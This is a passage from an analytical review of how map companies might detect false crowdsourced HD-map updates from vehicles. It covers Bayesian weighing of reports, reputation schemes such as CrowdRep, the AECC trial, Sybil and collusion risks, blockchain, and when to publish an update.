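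An unfamiliar attack is probably a harder test than an unfamiliar road. The paper gives separate results for each of the four attacks, and the features that best separate attackers from normal vehicles differ between attacks. It doesn't report training the system on some attacks and testing it on another. The researchers argue that the system looks for general inconsistencies, which may be true, but the experiments don't test this. Two of the four attacks also involve flooding, which gives a detector many messages to work with. A handful of false map reports would leave much less evidence.

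Recorded data can't show what happens after a vehicle accepts a false message. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, point out that in the VeReMi datasets, receivers' decisions never affect the traffic. They built a simulation in which 150 of 1,870 vehicles could change speed in response to messages. In one sequence, a vehicle reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, which influenced another vehicle. A detector would have no reason to reject that second message, because it was true. Similarly, fake congestion could make real drivers slow down and so produce genuine reports of slow traffic.

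### No measured effect on a map

None of these studies measures how an attack or a detector affects a map. They count correctly classified messages, vehicles or roads, and Gaber and colleagues also record braking and collisions. A study of map updates would have to count the false entries the company published with and without the detector, and the genuine changes it delayed or rejected.

The detectors could help a map company indirectly. If 40 cars report that a lane has been repainted, the detectors might find from the cars' broadcasts that 35 of them are fake. But the company would need to know which broadcasts and which map reports came from the same vehicle. A car may send its map reports over the mobile network through the manufacturer's account, and its safety messages by short-range radio under a changing pseudonym. Linking the two would reveal where the driver has been, unless a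 trusted body made the comparison and told the company only how many cars were real.

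## Checking map updates before publication: CrowdRep and the AECC trial

A map company can judge map reports before changing the map, without linking them to radio broadcasts, by checking how many cars independently support a change and how reliable those cars have been. Researchers have proposed several systems that do this, many of which record the results on a blockchain. The evidence for them comes mostly from simulations. AECC's 2023 industry trial showed that the parts of such a system can work together, but AECC doesn't describe any test with a false report.

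### Three reports or one

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a lane near a building site has changed. Its cars detect 80% of real changes, but they also report a change on 10% of drives where nothing has changed. A report is therefore eight times as likely if the lane has changed as if it hasn't.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability. The company starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by 8 for each report:

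- One report gives 8 to 9, or 47%.
- Two reports give 64 to 9, or 88%.
- Three reports give 512 to 9, or 98%.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. If one sender produced all three, the second and third add no information and the answer is still 47%. Reports from honest cars may not be independent either, for example when the cars run the same software and misread the same worn marking.

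The company usually won't know whether the reports are independent. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that an attacker has sent all three reports about a lane that hasn't changed. Without an attacker, three cars would all make the same mistake only 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%), so an attacker is by far the most likely source of three false reports. The probability that the change is real falls from 98% to about 84%.

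More reports of the same kind can't fully fix this. If there is always a 1% chance that one attacker controls all the reports, the probability can never exceed 92%, however many cars seem to agree. Extra reports help only if they make such an attack less likely, which depends on how hard each identity is to obtain.

Reports of no change are very useful because, with the same error rates, each one multiplies the odds of a real change by 20%/90%, or about 0.22. Four honest cars that drive past and report no change would bring the 98% down to 12%. But if cars upload data only when they find a difference, the system never receives those four reports.

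### How CrowdRep uses reputation

*CrowdRep* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving each contributing vehicle a reputation score. Vehicles in the area of a proposed update form a peer-to-peer network and reach a consensus on the update, and the system then adjusts the contributors' reputations to match the outcome. The system uses a blockchain, a ledger copied across many participants in which each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block.

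In their later survey, Wijaya and colleagues compare a proposed map update to a new block in a blockchain, which members verify before they add it. Vehicles would verify the update by checking whether they detect the same change. They want to guard against an attack in which a fleet of vehicles sends false data about one area.

In simulation, CrowdRep sorted vehicles into categories by the quality of their data. It tolerated "a significant amount of attackers (not a majority)" with only a small loss of accuracy in the positions of map elements. The abstract doesn't give figures for the number of attackers or the loss of accuracy.

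Average position error is also a poor measure of a targeted attack. If an attacker moves one sign out of 100 by 2 metres, the average error rises by only 2 centimetres, but a car that relies on that sign still has an error of 2 metres.

The condition about majorities is important, as a simple example of reputation-weighted voting shows. (The numbers and the rule are invented, not CrowdRep's.) Three honest cars have a reputation of 0.9 each, so their votes add up to 2.7. Five attackers have a reputation of 0.5 each, so their votes add up to 2.5 and they lose. Without the weighting, the attackers would have won five to three.

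With a sixth attacker, the false update wins by 3.0 to 2.7. Suppose the system then adds 0.05 to the reputation of each car on the winning side and subtracts 0.1 from each car on the losing side. The honest cars drop to 0.8 and the attackers rise to 0.55, so next time five attackers are enough. A system that updates reputations from its own consensus can therefore reward the wrong cars, and each successful attack makes the next one easier.

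The majority is also counted only among nearby vehicles. *DMap* (2019), another blockchain design, has roadside equipment compare each vehicle's data with its neighbours' and reject the data that differs. *DMap* concedes that this may fail where malicious vehicles outnumber honest ones, but argues that an attacker would struggle to compromise most of the many connected vehicles in an area. That argument is fair for a city centre but weak for a mountain road, where there are likely to be few vehicles to compromise.

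Even attackers spread at random would sometimes form a majority on quiet roads. If 20% of contributors are dishonest and five cars report on a road, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 6%. With 25 cars, the chance of a dishonest majority is less than one in 2,000. Real attackers would presumably not spread out at random, so their share of the whole fleet is a poor guide to the risk to a particular lane.

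### The trial by Toyota and Intel

AECC's *Enabling Trusted HD Mapping Data Updates in a Multi-organizational Distributed Edge* (2023) describes a trial by Toyota and Intel. The trial was designed for companies that may want to maintain a map together without trusting each other. It used edge servers, which process data close to the vehicles, and two ledgers, one for credentials and one for map data.

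The first ledger authenticated vehicles. The carmaker gave each vehicle a credential containing a unique identifier and shared the credential's format with the ledger. When a vehicle tried to upload or download map data, any ledger node could check the credential, so the organisations didn't need a central authority. The team also tested invalid credentials "successfully", which presumably means the system rejected them.

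The map test then went as follows:

1. Vehicle 1 sent data showing a traffic accident to the first edge server.
2. Vehicle 2 sent data showing congestion to the same server.
3. Vehicle 3 sent data showing an accident to the second server.
4. The servers turned the data into map updates and cross-validated them through the second ledger.
5. Vehicle 4, connected to a third server, downloaded the new map with the new traffic situation.

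AECC concluded that organisations can securely share map data for cross-validation, that a blockchain can handle map updates in a distributed network, and that distributed authentication works and preserves privacy. The first two conclusions seem reasonable for a demonstration with four vehicles.

But AECC gives no figures for delay, map accuracy or the number of vehicles the system could handle. It cites an earlier trial for its claim that maps can be updated just in time. It also doesn't give the rule the servers used to decide that the reports agreed, even though the vehicles' reports didn't all match. Congestion could indicate an accident or an ordinary rush hour. If congestion is only twice as likely after an accident as without one, the calculation above gives 93% for two accident reports and one congestion report, compared with 98% for three accident reports.

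AECC considered conflicts between reports that arise without anyone falsifying data. For example, one camera may record the moment before an accident and another the crash itself, or snow may cover a lens. The trial tested whether a vehicle without a valid credential could gain access, but AECC doesn't describe the case that matters for message falsification, in which a vehicle with a valid credential reports an accident that never happened.

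The design does have two advantages over many crowdsourced systems. The vehicles uploaded raw data, so the servers could re-examine it. Each vehicle also had one identifier from its manufacturer, so three credentials meant three vehicles, which isn't true of V2X pseudonym certificates. But every organisation in the system could use the same identifier, which would make a car easy to follow from one service to another. That is hard to reconcile with AECC's conclusion about privacy.

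### Scoring strangers

A reputation-based system needs a rule for cars with no history. If it ignores newcomers, it never gains new contributors, but if it accepts their reports, an attacker can discard a bad reputation by rejoining as a newcomer.

Giving newcomers less weight is the usual compromise, but an attacker can still succeed by using more identities. Suppose the company treats a newcomer's report as only twice as likely when the change is real as when it isn't. Three newcomers then multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, as much as one established car. Nine newcomers count as much as three established cars and bring the probability to 98%. The protection again depends on how much an identity costs.

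Lai, Du and colleagues (2019), in *A Trust-based Real-time Map Updating Scheme*, use each vehicle's public key as its identifier and record proof of its certificate on a blockchain. A fog node, which is a small server near the road, checks incoming messages with Bayesian inference before it forwards road conditions to the map server. It then rates each sender, and the rating changes the sender's trust value. (Wijaya and colleagues' survey calls CrowdRep the first application of blockchain to HD map updates, but this scheme came three years earlier and also aims to supply driverless cars with high-precision maps.)

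Lai and colleagues conclude from a security analysis that the scheme prevents Sybil attacks. That conclusion holds only if no vehicle can get several certificates, so it would fail under the US V2X system, which gives each car 20 at once.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Fair Map-Data-Sharing Mechanism for Vehicular Networks*, give the fullest treatment of newcomers. Every vehicle starts with the same initial reputation, R₀, and the system updates its accumulated reputation H after each contribution:

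Hⱼ = α × Hⱼ₋₁ + (1 − α) × Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the reputation the vehicle obtained in its latest contribution and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much history counts. With α = 0.8, a vehicle with an accumulated reputation of 0.50 that obtains 0.90 moves to 0.58.

A separate reward grows with the number of consecutive reliable contributions. It rises slowly at first, so a single good report earns little trust, then rises quickly and levels off. If the curve is steepest at five contributions, a vehicle gets about 2% of the maximum reward after one, 47% after five and 93% after ten.

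The penalty works in the opposite direction and takes effect quickly. Its multiplier is 0.37 after one unreliable contribution, 0.44 after two in a row and 0.48 after three, and it never exceeds 0.5. Another rule is meant to protect a vehicle that makes one honest mistake, but the explanation is confusing because it treats a low accumulated reputation first as a sign of an accident and then as a sign of malice.

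Fan and colleagues also address the conflict between reputation and privacy. A vehicle changes its pseudonym after every round of data sharing, and only a trusted authority, the Vehicle Administration, can link the pseudonyms. The authority calculates the reputation, so the map company can use a vehicle's record without learning which vehicle it is. However, everyone has to trust the authority.

The map company pays for the data through a reverse auction. Each vehicle offers an amount of data at a price, and the company buys within its budget. Fan and colleagues cite a figure that only 30% of users are willing to share vehicle data, so payment is probably sensible. But payment also gives even people who don't care what the map shows a reason to invent vehicles, which makes strict registration more important.

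The paper's list of threats covers tracking a vehicle, linking its contributions and intercepting its data, but not false map reports. The formulas also work only if somebody has already judged each contribution reliable or unreliable, which is the hard part for a map.

### One lie among many true reports

Another weakness of giving each car a single score is that a dishonest car can report almost everything correctly and lie about one object, and the correct reports then hide the lie. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness in shared perception.

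A common way to score a car's reliability is to divide its correct reports by its total reports, after adding one imaginary correct report and one imaginary false one so that a car with no reports starts at 50%. A car with 500 correct reports about other places and five false reports about one lane scores 501/507, or 99%. If the company scores the car's reports about that lane separately, the car's score for the lane is 1/7, or 14%.

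Liu and colleagues' system, SABER, uses both kinds of score. It keeps a general score for each car. When it finds repeated contradictions about a particular object, it opens a separate score for that car and object, and the car's overall trust can't be higher than its lowest separate score. SABER checks the car only against evidence from other cars, so its earlier reports can't support its later ones.

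On OPV2V, a simulated benchmark for shared perception, SABER's AUC was up to 0.427 higher than that of MATE, a method that pools all of a car's reports. This is a very large improvement, but it is the best case, and the tests had only one attacker at a time.

A map company could borrow the idea and keep a score for each combination of car and map element. These scores would build up more slowly than in shared perception, where a car sends data about the same object many times within seconds, because a car might pass a given lane twice a day or once a year. To avoid penalising the first car to report a genuine change, the company could wait for later reports to settle a contradiction, then raise that car's score if it was right.

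### Groups that support each other

Colluding vehicles are harder to deal with than a single vehicle that sends false reports because they can confirm each other's reports and raise each other's reputations. They may all be real cars with valid credentials, in which case a Sybil detector would correctly flag none of them.

*Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2018) simulates an attack on how vehicles choose miners, the participants that add blocks to a blockchain. The choice depends partly on reputation. A malicious candidate behaves well for five minutes, then starts to misbehave towards 50 honest vehicles while ten compromised vehicles continue to give it good ratings. Its reputation still falls sharply because each honest vehicle also considers the others' opinions.

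The result is encouraging, but honest vehicles outnumbered the colluders by five to one. Sharing opinions helps when most of them are honest, but on a road where colluders were the majority, it would presumably spread the colluders' opinions.

*GOLIATH* (2025) reduces the reward of participants that interact mostly with each other, so members of a closed group gain little when they support each other. It also ignores entries whose sender and target are the same participant. When two participants contradict each other, it penalizes the one with the lower reputation.

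The first rule is good, but it could also penalise honest vehicles that happen to travel together, such as a company's delivery vans or the few cars in a remote valley. The rule about contradictions assumes that dishonest participants have lower reputations on average, which is probably true of careless attackers but not of anyone who built up a good record first. The rule would also make a newcomer lose every dispute with an established car.

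### Clear pictures and true pictures

*CleanMAP* (Shaw, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) assesses the quality of the data instead of the sender's record. It uses an AI model to score each image, mainly on how visible the lane markings are. It then averages the scores of the images in each local map and merges only the best local maps.

The researchers compared several selections on six stretches of road:

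| Local maps merged | Average error in lane position |
|---|---|
| All, without filtering | 0.37 m |
| Best five | 0.34 m |
| Best one | 0.30 m |
| Best three | 0.28 m |

Choosing the best three maps cut the error by about a quarter, bringing it below the 0.32-metre limit that the researchers took from Křehlík and colleagues. Using one map was slightly worse, since a single good drive still has errors that other drives could correct.

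Shaw and colleagues also report 84.88% accuracy compared with human evaluators. This figure is the model's average score divided by the humans' average score (7.3/8.6), so it doesn't measure how often the two agreed on individual images.

The 18,937 test images came from one Xiaopeng G3 driven in Beijing, so the test shows how the system handles good and bad drives, but not how it handles disagreement between independent owners' cars. The researchers also didn't test it against attackers. CleanMAP was built to handle noise, so a true report from a rainy night could score lower than an invented one.

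Filtering by quality can weaken a defence that relies on the number of reports. If a company collects 30 local maps and merges the best three, the other 27 don't affect the merged map. The company could instead use all the reports to decide whether the lane has changed, and only the clearest ones to work out exactly where it now runs.

### What the blockchain adds

Two kinds of consensus are easy to confuse in these proposals. The computers that run a blockchain agree on what the ledger contains, which is separate from whether the cars agree on what the road looks like. If most of the cars in an area report a false lane, the ledger will hold a permanent, consistent record of it.

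A blockchain does protect the record afterwards. Because each block contains the previous block's hash and several organisations hold copies, none of them can quietly change an old report or a reputation score. *Crowdsourced Traffic Event Detection and Source Reputation Assessment Using Smart Contracts* gives this as the reason for putting its scoring on a blockchain, namely to remove the single authority and make manipulation by an institution harder. (A smart contract is a program that runs on the blockchain.)

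This is useful when several carmakers and map companies share a map, as in the AECC trial, but much less so when one company collects the reports, runs the servers and publishes the map. That company could keep an ordinary signed log and give an outside auditor a copy, which would expose most later changes at lower cost.

The ledger could also supply the history a company needs to recheck a banned car's reports, but so could an ordinary database. Records of a driver's movements are also hard to delete from a blockchain.

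Blockchains also have low throughput, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, and their design uses one mainly for bids, reputations and rewards. The design still relies on a central authority, the Vehicle Administration, to register vehicles and calculate reputations. This is probably unavoidable, because some organisation has to establish that each identity belongs to a real car. If a public blockchain let anyone create identities for free, one attacker could pose as many cars, as on Waze.

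### How long to wait

All of these checks work better with more reports, which take time to collect. In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) used simulation to study how many cars it takes to map the 33 signs on a 1.2-kilometre stretch of city road. The simulated cameras missed about 10% of the signs they should have seen and misread some others.

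The F1 score of the resulting map was about 0.75 with five cars and about 0.95 with more than 25. Beyond about 30, more cars mainly improved the accuracy of the sign positions. The researchers concluded that about 30 journeys by different vehicles were enough in this setting. There were no attackers, so that number accounts only for honest mistakes.

The time needed to collect 30 journeys depends on the road. The table assumes that 1% of passing cars contribute, that each journey comes from a different car, and that these cars arrive evenly through the day.

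| Cars per day | Contributing cars per day | Time to get 3 reports | Time to get 30 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 43 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 200 | 2 | 1.5 days | 15 days |

A seven-hour wait is fine for a repainted lane, but even 43 minutes is far too long for a fallen tree. On the quietest road, the tree would probably be gone before the third report.

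Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues' system speeds this up with a "job request". When a car reports a change, the server requests observations from every contributing car that enters the area until the map is good enough. This should also help against false reports, because the server then receives reports from cars that found no change. Four such reports can outweigh three false ones, as calculated earlier.

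The company also doesn't need the same level of proof for every update. If it publishes an update that has a probability p of being true, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F, where F is the harm done by a false entry. If it waits, the expected harm is p × D, where D is the harm of delaying a true one. Publishing is better when

p > F / (F + D).

Suppose a false warning about a fallen tree makes cars slow down, and missing a real tree is 20 times worse. The company should then publish the warning if the chance that the tree is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so a single report with a 47% chance of being true is more than enough. This lets one dishonest car slow down traffic. The company can limit the damage by making the warning expire quickly unless other cars confirm it, and by using it to make cars more cautious without changing the lanes they follow.

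If publishing a false lane is 50 times worse than briefly delaying a true change, the threshold is 50/51, or 98.0%. Three independent reports, which give a probability of 98.3%, would just be enough. But if there is a constant 1% chance that one attacker controls all the reports, the probability can't rise above 92%, however many arrive. The company would need evidence from outside the attacker's control, such as a notice from the road authority or a visit by its own survey vehicle. It can't send a survey vehicle to every reported change, but it could send one to quiet roads where a few unfamiliar cars are the only ones reporting a new lane.
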